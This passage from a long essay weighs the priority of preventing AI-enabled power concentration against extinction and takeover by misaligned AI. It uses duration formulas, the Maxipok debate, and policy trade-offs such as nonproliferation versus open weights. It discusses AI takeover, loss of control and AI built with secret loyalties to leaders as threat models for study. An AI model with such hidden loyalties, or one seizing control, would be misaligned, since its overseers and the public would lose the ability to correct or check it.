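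The exit rate also works like a discount rate, because the more likely it is that something will undo an effect, the less the effect's later years are worth. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* makes this point about efforts to improve the far future in general. A higher *h* moves lock-in further below extinction because it discounts only the loss from lock-in. A higher *e* brings the two closer together because it discounts the losses from both.

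Growth has the opposite effect to discounting. Tarsney considers a future in which people settle space, so that civilization's potential value grows with the cube of time. If lock-in doesn't change the pace of that growth, the weight on *d* becomes the fourth power of what it was. In the first case, the weight falls from 1/11 to about 1/14,600, and the loss falls from 4.5% to about 0.003% of what extinction would destroy, because almost all the value would come long after the regime had fallen. A permanent regime would still mean a 50% loss, and lasting damage of 5% would still mean a 5% loss. People who expect enormous growth should therefore worry about whether a regime would be permanent or do lasting damage, and much less about one that would end without doing any.

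Growth can also change *d*. Ord distinguishes losses of a fixed size from losses of a fixed proportion. The destruction of a species or a work of art may be a loss of fixed size, and the loss of a language plausibly is too. If civilization later becomes a thousand times as valuable, the loss of the language may stay the same size and so become a tiny share of the total. The harm from an oppressive regime that spreads to every new settlement remains the same share, because the number of people it harms grows with civilization.

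### When nobody knows the exit rate

Nobody knows *h* for a regime run by AGI. If such regimes ended at the historical rate for unbroken autocracy, about 92% per century, the first case would be only about 0.05% as bad as extinction. If they never ended, it would be 50% as bad.

Using a middling estimate of *h* would be a mistake, because a small chance of permanence can account for most of the expected loss. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the historical rate applies and a 10% chance that the regime is permanent. The expected loss is then about 5% of the loss from extinction, and about 99% of that expected loss comes from the possibility of permanence. Someone who thinks a dictatorship would almost certainly fall within a few centuries can still have good reason to worry mainly about the case in which it doesn't.

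A well-known objection to this reasoning is that it can be "fanatical", meaning that it relies on small probabilities of extreme outcomes. Tarsney finds that allowing for uncertainty makes the case for improving the far future more robust, but also exposes it to this objection. Relying on a 10% chance of permanence doesn't seem fanatical, but many people would refuse to let a one-in-a-billion chance decide anything, whatever the arithmetic implied. The same objection applies to very unlikely forms of extinction.

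The formula also assumes that a society that avoided this lock-in would have stayed free. Tarsney points out that a difference lasts only if both the state we reach and the state we would otherwise have been in are stable. Suppose a permanent regime would destroy half of all value, but a society that escapes it has a 1% chance per century of falling under a similar regime later. With *e* at 0.1%, the loss from a regime that takes hold today drops from 50% to about 8% of the loss from extinction, because most of the damage would probably have happened anyway.

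Ord thinks it is easier to show that preventing an existential catastrophe makes a lasting difference, because irreversibility is part of the definition. With most other improvements, somebody has to explain why later generations would not have made them anyway. For entrenched power, the explanation might be that the first years after AGI are unusually dangerous and that a free society that got through them could protect itself. If free societies remained fragile forever, preventing one dictatorship would do much less for the far future.

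### Outcomes worse than extinction

Extinction reduces the value of each later century to zero, but a regime could push it below zero. If *d*, the fraction of an ordinary century's value lost under the regime, is 1, life under the regime is on the whole no better than no life at all. If *d* is 1.5, each century is half as bad as an ordinary century would have been good, and a permanent regime would be one and a half times as bad as extinction.

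A temporary regime has to be worse still to outweigh extinction, because better times may follow. If it leaves no lasting damage, it is worse than extinction only when *d* exceeds 1 + *h*/*e*. That means *d* would have to exceed 11 with the long future in the first case, but only 1.1 with the short future in the third.

Most people who have lived under dictatorships seem to have found life worth living, so an ordinary tyranny would probably keep *d* below 1. But *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that there is no natural limit to how bad a future could be. It describes a future in which all the solar system's resources support a huge number of beings in excruciating suffering, and says that ten times as many such beings would plausibly be ten times as bad. Even a small chance of such a future could matter more than a larger chance of extinction. The formula can't be used to determine whether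 AI makes such a future likely.

### Maxipok and the assumption behind it

Bostrom's Maxipok rule, to maximize the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, leaves out most of these gradations. In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) trace the rule to an assumption they call Dichotomy, that almost all futures are either near-best or near-worthless and that nothing people do can produce much in between. If Dichotomy held, every *d* in the formula would be close to 0 or 1. A permanent lock-in would either hardly matter or be about as bad as extinction, and a permanent loss of 5% or 50% would almost never occur.

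Bostrom wrote that existential risk would be a less useful concept if many equally plausible futures varied continuously in value. But he suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations would approach the best course over time.

MacAskill and Assadi's longer paper, *Beyond Existential Risk*, considers three arguments for Dichotomy. The first, suggested by Bostrom, is that a society that achieves even 1% of what is possible might go on to achieve 90%, because its people would keep discovering what is good and acting on it. Such a society would be like an object that comes close enough to a planet to be captured by it.

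An argument from economics supports this. As people grow richer, they may get less satisfaction from further spending on themselves, while their wish to do good stays as strong. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone's satisfaction from spending *x* on themselves and *y* on moral aims is ln *x* + 0.001*y*. They would spend up to 1,000 on themselves and everything beyond that on moral aims. Someone with a million would therefore spend 99.9% of it on doing good, even if their wish to do good is weak.

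MacAskill and Assadi reply that not all selfish wishes fade this way. People might want to live as long as possible or to collect star systems. If many people each want to be the richest, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. They might also have mistaken moral aims and spend their fortunes on endless temples to a favoured god. A dictator might find out what is good and not care. These objections seem strong, since the argument works only if nearly everyone with power has both good motives and correct beliefs.

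The second argument is that value has an upper limit and that a good society can come close to it fairly easily. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a hundred billion happy, free people who suffer very little and live among unspoiled nature. Few of us would give up this future for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. On this argument, almost any decent future might be nearly as good as the best.

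But the limit would have to be in the right place. If it is too low, the world may already be close to it, and a long future would add little. If it is too high, decent futures will fall well short. And if goodness has a limit while badness has none, terrible futures can still differ enormously in how bad they are. MacAskill and Assadi add that people can reach about 10²² star systems. If a single good society nearly exhausts the possible good, then even a tiny chance that someone fills all those systems with suffering could make humanity's survival bad on average, which would undermine Maxipok. With a limit on total value, one also can't value each period separately, so the duration formula would no longer apply.

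The third argument is that the best use of resources might be more than a thousand times as good as almost any other likely use. Every future that missed it would then be close to worthless by comparison. Some people report experiences far better than the rest of their lives, and in one survey over half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise much more slowly than their physical causes, and there are signs that pleasure does too.

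MacAskill and Assadi describe a choice between two ways to spend ten years. In the first, the whole ten years are as good as the best experiences of your life. In the second, you have three days of the best possible experience, then neutral experience for the rest. Three days is about 1/1,200 of ten years, so anyone who prefers the first option apparently doesn't think the best possible experience is 1,200 times as good as the best they have known. But they may just be unable to imagine how good the best possible experience would be. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided about this argument.

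The first of their two general objections to Dichotomy is that different groups may divide up the future's resources. If those who use them in the best way control 30%, the future reaches at least 30% of its potential even if everyone else wastes their share. But with millions of groups, the differences might average out and leave every surviving future with about the same value, so surviving until the division would matter most after all.

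Their second objection is based on uncertainty about Dichotomy. Someone who gives Dichotomy a 50% chance, and otherwise expects futures of all qualities, should still expect many futures of middling quality. A defender could answer that the best futures would be far better if Dichotomy were true, so that possibility deserves extra weight. MacAskill and Assadi reply that nobody knows how to compare value across moral theories, and that this method would favour ever more extreme theories, however little evidence supported them.

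The case against Dichotomy is good, though the paper concedes that the matter isn't obvious. The example of divided resources is the most persuasive part, because it requires only two lasting groups with different aims, and such groups have been common throughout history.

### Two kinds of impact

To compare actions without assuming Dichotomy, *Beyond Existential Risk* divides an action's effect on expected value into two parts. Let *P*₀ be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if we do nothing useful, and *K*₀ the expected value of the future if we avoid it. Let *P*₁ and *K*₁ be the same quantities if we take the action, and count a catastrophe as zero. The change in expected value is

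(*P*₁ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*₁(*K*₁ − *K*₀).

The first term is the *existential impact*, which comes from making a catastrophe more or less likely. The second is the *trajectory impact*, which comes from making the future better or worse if no catastrophe happens. Under Maxipok, only the existential impact counts.

The two conflict in the case of the authoritarian world government, which removes this century's 1% risk of extinction from biological terrorism but permanently lowers value by 5%. *P*₀ is 0.99, *K*₀ and *P*₁ are 1, and *K*₁ is 0.95. The existential impact is +0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05, so expected value falls from 0.99 to 0.95, but under Maxipok one should still choose the world government.

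The answer changes if authoritarian control might end. With *d* at 0.05 and no lasting damage, the expected loss is 0.05*e*/(*e* + *h*). The two choices are equally good when this loss equals the 0.01 that the government saves, which happens when *h* = 4*e*. If *e* is 0.1% per century, the break-even exit rate is 0.4% per century. Authoritarian control would then last 20,000 years on average, a fifth of civilization's expected lifetime. If people could expect to end it sooner, forming the government would be the better choice.

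No exit rate would be high enough to justify forming the government if it would leave the future 1% less valuable even after its control had ended. A clause dissolving the government after 50 years would be of little use if the government's schools and courts had already changed what later generations were willing to question.

The example also depends on the danger being confined to this century. Suppose instead that terrorists posed a 1% risk of extinction in every century, on top of an *e* of 0.1% from other causes. Without the government, civilization could expect to last about 91 centuries. With it, civilization could expect 1,000 centuries, each worth 95% as much, for a total of 950. The government would be more than ten times as good as the alternative, even though its control never ended. Removing a brief danger does not justify a permanent loss of freedom, but removing a permanent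 danger could if nothing less would work.

### A rule of thumb

Owen Cotton-Barratt, with whom Ord discussed his framework, objects that Maxipok is a heuristic and so can't be true or false. He writes in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies* that no heuristic is always right, and that we should judge this one by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might have adopted. A single failure, such as the world government example, would then be weak evidence against it.

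This is a fair reading of Bostrom, who called Maxipok a rule of thumb. MacAskill and Assadi test a stronger version, on which, in the highest-stakes decisions, any action that is among the best overall must also be nearly the best at reducing existential risk. Cotton-Barratt doubts he would have accepted this version even when he broadly agreed with Maxipok. He also thinks anyone discarding the rule should offer practical guidance for doing better. MacAskill and Assadi make several suggestions, but he says they don't directly argue that following these suggestions would be better in expectation than following Maxipok. A simple rule also has practical advantages, since rival governments that disagree about almost everything else may still agree not to end the world.

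Cotton-Barratt also proposes a weaker form of Dichotomy. He suggests that most lock-ins that would predictably move civilization away from the best outcomes would leave it with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have had. These lock-ins would then count as existential catastrophes, which Maxipok already recommends preventing. He stresses "most" and accepts that a division of the universe between good and bad groups would be an exception. He presents the claim about most lock-ins as an intuition, without a detailed argument.

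Whether a lock-in counts as an existential catastrophe depends on its exit rate as well as its severity. Greaves defines an existential catastrophe as an event that loses more than a large fraction of what extinction would lose, and the duration formula calculates the share lost. If the threshold is 90%, a regime that destroys all value while it lasts but leaves no lasting damage qualifies only if *h* is less than a ninth of *e*. For a civilization with an *e* of 0.1%, that means a chance of escape below about 1 in 9,000 per century. If the threshold is 50%, the limit is 1 in 1,000. A regime that permanently destroys half of all value doesn't qualify under either threshold, though it only just misses the 50% one.

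People who follow Maxipok should therefore already treat the worst and most durable forms of entrenched power as seriously as extinction. They disagree with MacAskill and Assadi about milder or shorter forms, which meet neither threshold for an existential catastrophe but may be much more likely. The formula suggests that these deserve some weight. If a regime is 9% as bad as extinction and ten times as likely, its expected harm is 90% as large.

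MacAskill and Assadi propose working on a broader set of "grand challenges", which they define as events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. A decision would meet this standard if it removed a 0.1% chance of extinction, a 2% chance of a permanent 5% loss, or a 2.2% chance of the temporary lock-in in the first row of the table.

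## Whether irreversibility supports putting systemic harms first

The duration formula compares how bad two outcomes would be, but people with limited time and money also need to know how likely each one is and how much they could do to prevent it. With those questions added, the argument for putting systemic harms first has three premises:

1. Irreversible losses deserve priority over losses that people can later repair.
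2. Some systemic harms are about as irreversible as extinction.
3. Those harms are likely and preventable enough to rank above extinction and takeover by misaligned AI.

Even if all three are true, they support prioritising only some systemic harms. Of the eleven that Narayanan and Kapoor list, concentration of power, mass surveillance, democratic backsliding and support for authoritarianism could all contribute to a regime that nobody can remove. Inequality could last as long if the owners of AI captured the government. Job losses in particular occupations and worse working conditions can ruin lives, but they would become permanent only if the people who suffer them also lost the power to change them. The argument therefore favours work on entrenched power over work on most other systemic harms, and prioritising the rest of the list would require a different reason.

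### Irreversibility as one criterion among several

Preventing irreversible losses can't have absolute priority, because a small permanent loss may matter less than a large temporary one. Two prominent frameworks for AI safety give irreversibility a more limited role.

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a dangerous ability in its models only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Entrenched power might meet the last condition, because a slow harm can qualify if nobody could remedy it. The other conditions are harder to meet. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and neither measures the loss of a say in government. It is also difficult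 to test in advance how much a model would help a ruler stay in power. The three categories OpenAI chose to track were biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, uses "systemic risk" in a legal sense, for large-scale risks that come from the most capable models. Being difficult or impossible to reverse is one of several characteristics that contribute to making a risk systemic under the code, but it is not essential. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Concentration of power appears only among the examples of other risks they should consider.

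Both frameworks rely on the companies that build AI to assess it. That may work for a biological weapon, which no AI company wants to help make, but it works less well for concentrated power, because the company doing the assessment could be among those gaining it.

### Small harms that add up

People often separate existential risks from social ones by asking whether society could recover from the damage. Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that this division overlooks how one kind of risk can lead to the other. The usual "decisive" hypothesis is that an existential catastrophe is a sudden event, such as a takeover by superintelligent AI. Ord, for example, describes a true existential catastrophe as the decisive moment at which humanity failed. Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event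 causes an "unrecoverable collapse".

The smaller disruptions include disinformation, cyberattacks, leaks of personal data, discrimination, surveillance and job losses from automation. Society could recover from any one of them. But together they might weaken democratic institutions, markets and social trust so much that a modest shock in one place would cause failures elsewhere that make one another worse.

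A simple model with invented numbers shows why the same shock can be harmless at one time and disastrous at another. Suppose a society can absorb any shock up to size *R*, and the chance of a larger one in a given year is 2<sup>−*R*</sup>. With *R* at 10, the yearly risk of collapse is about 0.1%. If accumulated damage cuts *R* to 5, the risk rises 32-fold to about 3%, even though shocks are no larger or more frequent than before. *R* falls only if disruptions do damage faster than institutions repair it.

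If Kasirzadeh is right, someone who cares only about existential catastrophe still has a reason to reduce systemic harms. But on this account only the collapse is irreversible, not the harms that lead to it. For this purpose, those harms matter only as far as they weaken society's ability to cope with shocks, and discrimination might be terrible for its victims while hardly affecting that ability. Calling the collapse irreversible also requires a reason why survivors could never rebuild. Kasirzadeh leaves locating the critical thresholds to other work, so the hypothesis describes a possible route to catastrophe but doesn't establish how likely it is.

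Kulveit and colleagues describe a different danger, gradual disempowerment, which can happen without a triggering event or a collapse. An economy run by AI could grow quickly and withstand every shock while its people lost all influence over it. Its resilience would make the loss harder to reverse.

### If AI is a normal technology

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor compare their shift of focus to Kasirzadeh's distinction but note important differences. Kasirzadeh's account still depends largely on hostile actors such as cyberattackers, whereas they are concerned "simply about the current path of capitalism". They also think the harms they describe are unlikely to be existential. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan advises worrying about "unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence".

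They therefore put systemic harms first without accepting that any of these harms would be as irreversible as extinction. They would also object to ranking risks by expected harm, because they think nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and poker players can calculate their odds from the rules. AI forecasters have no useful set of similar past events and no precise model, so they give personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of policies are equally uncertain, and people with different moral views disagree about how bad extinction would be.

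This objection applies equally to estimates of entrenched power, so it doesn't support putting systemic harms first. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would be useful, or at least harmless, if their assumptions were wrong, and that people with very different values could accept. Their warning against false precision is fair, but a government that spends more on one danger than on another is still judging which deserves more, and a rough probability at least gives critics something to challenge.

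#### Does slow adoption make harm reversible?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and institutions to adapt as AI spreads. Electric generators were in use for nearly 40 years before they brought large gains in productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganize work. A similar delay would give societies time to correct mistakes with AI. It would also keep rulers dependent on soldiers, officials and workers for longer, which makes permanent rule less likely.

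But people can use that time only if they notice a harm, can trace its cause and still have the power to act. Narayanan and Kapoor's own comparison of cars with social media shows that these conditions aren't always met. When a faulty car causes an accident, people can usually trace the fault to the manufacturer, whose reputation suffers at once. The harms of social media are much harder to attribute, researchers still disagree about them, and regulators have been slow to respond. A gradual concentration of power looks more like the harms of social media, because it need not come from any single purchase, law or merger.

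Some harmful uses may also spread faster than useful ones. Hospitals adopt AI slowly, in part because its mistakes hurt patients and regulators require evidence. A government that uses inaccurate AI to watch its opponents suffers little from the errors. *From Democracies to Autocracies* found that the features that help authoritarian control do not require highly accurate AI. Slow change does not guarantee recovery either, as the long democratic declines recorded by V-Dem show.

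Their newer argument relies on reform as well as time. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce STABL, a research organization that will study how societies can adapt to advanced AI. They describe existing institutions as an important source of stability, but say these institutions need "serious reforms" to keep serving their purpose. They accept that slowing change can buy valuable time, but oppose preserving the status quo for its own sake. They want resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it, to become central to managing AI's risks, and they call it the most neglected part of that work today.

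*Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an October interview with Narayanan on The Ezra Klein Show, introduces his view as the idea that past revolutionary technologies provide a road map for dealing with AI. That road map includes labour laws, safety standards and wider voting rights, all of which people had to fight for. The precedent would be less reassuring if AI weakened the press, unions or elections before similar reforms took place.

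#### A weaker argument from damaged correction

People who see AI as a normal technology can make a more modest argument that doesn't depend on permanent harm or AGI. They can argue for preventing some harms early because those harms last for decades, and because some of them also damage the means by which a society corrects its other mistakes, such as a free press, independent courts and fair elections.

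Suppose a society has ten serious problems and, with good institutions, a 10% chance of solving each one in any year. Each problem then lasts ten years on average. If weakened institutions reduce the chance to 2%, each lasts 50 years on average. The ten problems together then cause 400 additional years of harm, as much as 40 new problems would cause under good institutions. These numbers are invented, but they show why the decline of the press could matter more than a harm that looks worse at first.

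This argument fits well with the recommendations of Narayanan and Kapoor, who count protecting the free press and fair labour markets among the policies that would help whatever happens with AI. They could also use it to rank the harms they list, putting democratic backsliding above most job losses.

Irreversibility does not establish that systemic harms matter more than extinction. To argue that, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) have to rely on their separate judgment that catastrophic misalignment is speculative. They say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, so people who share their view still have reason to prepare for being wrong.

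The full argument is available mainly to people who expect AI to become powerful enough to entrench a regime but think humans will probably keep control of AI. They are a much smaller group than the people who worry about systemic harms.

### How likely entrenched power and takeover are

The available estimates of each outcome rest on different assumptions. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post from Forethought's newsletter, gives about a 23% chance that humanity's future will end up controlled by fewer than 25 people. This estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that people solve alignment, so that AI reliably does what its controllers want. The ranges around it are wide, and it combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates.

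Most of this risk comes from scenarios in which a head of government takes part. In the most likely ones, either an autocracy gets ahead of democratic countries in AI or the leader of a democracy joins forces with a leading AI company. Scenarios that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%, mainly because governments can see a company becoming too powerful and have the means to stop it.

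In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi judge that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. This is not an estimate of the chance of dictatorship, because they use "lock-in" for any state that civilization is extremely unlikely ever to leave. That could include rule by misaligned AI, a lasting division of star systems among several groups, or a permanent constitution that most people would welcome.

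An online forum post, *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, puts the chance that current trends will lead by default to stable autocracy at over 50%. Its author's simulation suggests that the opportunity to intervene ends around 2027, but the author expects the post to be wrong in specific ways. The post is weak evidence for such a high probability.

On the other side, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025) presents the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence. The institute expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods. *The Problem* also quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who has called 10% a reasonable estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years. In 2024 he said he actually thought the existential threat was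 above 50%.

Comparing Hinton's figures directly with the 23% would be a mistake, because the 23% applies only if people solve alignment. Let *A* be the chance that they do, given superintelligence this century. Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence takes over half the time if they don't, and that a takeover loses 95% of what extinction would. The expected loss from takeover is then 0.475(1 − *A*). The expected loss from rule by fewer than 25 people is 0.23*DA*, where *D* is how bad that rule would be relative to extinction. The two are equal when

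*A* = 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.23*D*).

| Rule by fewer than 25 people | *D* | Rule by a few is the larger expected loss if *A* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary, with some lasting damage | 9% | 96% |
| Permanent and oppressive | 60% | 77% |
| Permanent, with nothing of value left | 100% | 67% |
| Permanent and worse than extinction | 150% | 58% |

On these assumptions, only someone fairly optimistic about alignment would put entrenched power first. If people become more confident that AI will obey its owners, they should worry less about takeover and more about who the owners are. The table leaves out rule by larger groups, such as a party with thousands of members. Such rule could also become permanent, so including it would strengthen the case for putting entrenched power first.

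Which problem people should work on also depends on how much difference they can make. According to 80,000 Hours, only a few dozen people at a handful of organizations work on reducing the risk of AI-enabled power concentration, and even fewer do so full time. Each additional person may achieve more in such a small field. Suppose ten new researchers could lower either the chance of a permanent regime by 0.02 percentage points or the chance of a takeover by 0.01. If the regime would destroy 60% of the future's value and a takeover 95%, working to prevent the regime would save slightly more in expectation (0.012% of that value against 0.0095%), even if a takeover were more likely.

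Nobody has measured these effects, and a field may be small because few people can see what would work. But *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) recommends rules for the legitimate use of AI, technical measures to enforce them, and giving several groups the means to prevent a coup. These proposals need the cooperation of governments and AI companies, some of which could gain from a concentration of power.

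### Time to learn and ease of agreement

People who put extinction first can accept that a regime might last as long as extinction would, but still point out that gradual harms leave time to learn. If unemployment or surveillance grows over decades, a society can try one remedy, see it fail and try another, which nobody can do after extinction.

This reply is convincing if AI develops slowly. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that if AI greatly accelerates research, institutions that work at human speed will have no time for "slow trial and error". Forecasters disagree about how soon that could happen. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview, Ege Erdil gives around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gives a chance above 50%. Erdil's median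 date for full automation is 2040. In an earlier episode, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gives a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if development does not slow down.

An intelligence explosion would leave less time to learn about both entrenched power and AI takeover. A ruler with loyal superintelligence could become impossible to remove within months, so entrenched power would no longer be a gradual harm. If Erdil's later date is right, there would be more time to anticipate such a regime, but also more time to work on alignment. The speed of AI therefore distinguishes entrenched power from takeover less than it distinguishes both from slower harms such as job losses.

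People may also find it easier to agree on preventing extinction. The announcement for *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), an online discussion, includes a sample question about whether any other way to improve the future has such wide moral support. Almost every moral and political view condemns the death of everyone. Senior AI researchers, including Hinton, endorsed a one-sentence statement that ranks preventing extinction by AI alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. A similar statement about power would have to specify whose power was excessive, and the United States and China would probably disagree about that.

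However, people who agree on the goal may still disagree about the means. An international ban on more powerful AI would restrict companies and researchers on the basis of a danger that many of them doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They observe that much of the opposition to a California AI safety bill came from scholars who thought the government was overstepping its authority. Rules against secret loyalties in military AI might be easier to agree on within a democracy, since neither party wants the other's leader to have an army loyal only to that leader.

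*Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* offers another reason for keeping extinction first. Longtermists, who give great weight to the very long-run future, have increasingly turned to dangers such as extreme power concentration. The piece calls this change confusing because so few actions now could predictably affect the world in trillions of years. Someone can believe in permanent lock-in and still share this doubt. A person who helps a democracy stay ahead in AI might prevent a foreign dictatorship, or might help that democracy's leader become a dictator. Preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone has a more predictable effect on survival.

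That is a reason to prefer safeguards against anyone ruling permanently to attempts to decide who should rule. For example, a country can require several independent institutions to approve the use of military AI without knowing which leader would be worst.

### When safeguards conflict

Some measures that would reduce one danger would increase the other. Nonproliferation means limiting the number of groups that can obtain powerful AI, through export controls, licences or bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If only a few companies have the most powerful models, governments can monitor those companies more easily, and fewer people can misuse the models or lose control of them.

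But those few companies would also gain a great deal of power. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but objects that a handful of private companies increasingly decide who can work at the frontier and which research is permissible. Narayanan and Kapoor add that nonproliferation makes safety more fragile. If many applications rely on one model, a flaw in it affects them all, as when computer worms spread through Windows in the 2000s. Outside researchers would also lose the deep access that safety research requires.

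Davidson and colleagues identify three main risk factors: AI that is loyal only to an institution's leaders, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to AI that could help carry out a coup. Strict nonproliferation could create such exclusive access.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that strict controls cut the chance of a takeover from 10% to 7% but raise the chance of a permanent regime from 5% to 9%. If 95% of the future's value would be lost in a takeover and 60% under the regime, the controls reduce the expected loss from a takeover by 2.85% of that value and increase the expected loss from a regime by 2.4%, so they do slightly more good than harm. If they raised the chance of the regime to 10% instead, the increase would be 3%, and they would do more harm than good. Nobody can estimate these probabilities accurately enough to distinguish the two cases.

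Open release creates the opposite problem. It lets competitors, researchers and ordinary users check the power of the leading companies, but it might also let someone run a dangerous AI that no government could switch off. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this danger but recommend cautiously promoting open models for now, while preparing to change course if AI develops differently than they expect.

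A company that releases a model's weights can only partly change course. It can keep its next model closed, but it cannot recall the copies already released, and anyone who has one can go on using and modifying it. A restriction is easier to reverse in principle, since a government can end a licensing scheme whenever it chooses, but the companies that hold the licences might become powerful enough to prevent that. Restrictions might become irreversible in this way without anyone noticing when, whereas an open release is irreversible from a known day.

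This difference favours waiting to release a model if testing could soon reveal whether it is dangerous. It does not favour keeping every powerful model closed indefinitely, because the risk from concentrated power would keep growing after researchers had learned most of what they could from testing.

Some measures reduce both dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies to report incidents, and building early warning systems, none of which requires open weights or a monopoly. Hadshar, interviewed by Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, favours giving several branches of government access to the best AI. A legislature and courts with their own capable systems could check the executive without making those systems available to terrorists. The legislature and courts would also need independent technical staff, since a system supplied and controlled by the executive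 might serve the executive's interests.

Temporary commitments can also limit the harm from choosing the wrong safeguard. MacAskill and Assadi's proposal for treaties that lapse unless governments renew them could apply to AI licences as well. An unnecessary restriction would then end unless its supporters won a vote to keep it, so its opponents would not have to win a vote to repeal it. A commitment can also end when a condition is met. Christiano, for example, argues that AI companies should pause further progress in algorithms until they can secure their models and research secrets, because otherwise China could steal a superintelligence partway through an intelligence explosion. Better security would make theft less likely, but it would keep the models in a few hands, so the companies would still need outside oversight after the pause.

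A temporary restriction might lapse while the danger remains, perhaps because voters have stopped worrying about a disaster that it prevented. Or those who enforce it might use their power to make it permanent. If the chance of its becoming permanent is 5% in each five-year term, the chance reaches about 19% after four terms. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring a larger majority for each renewal and by having an institution that does not run the restrictions enforce the expiry date. That institution would need enough independent power, including its own AI, to make the other institutions obey.
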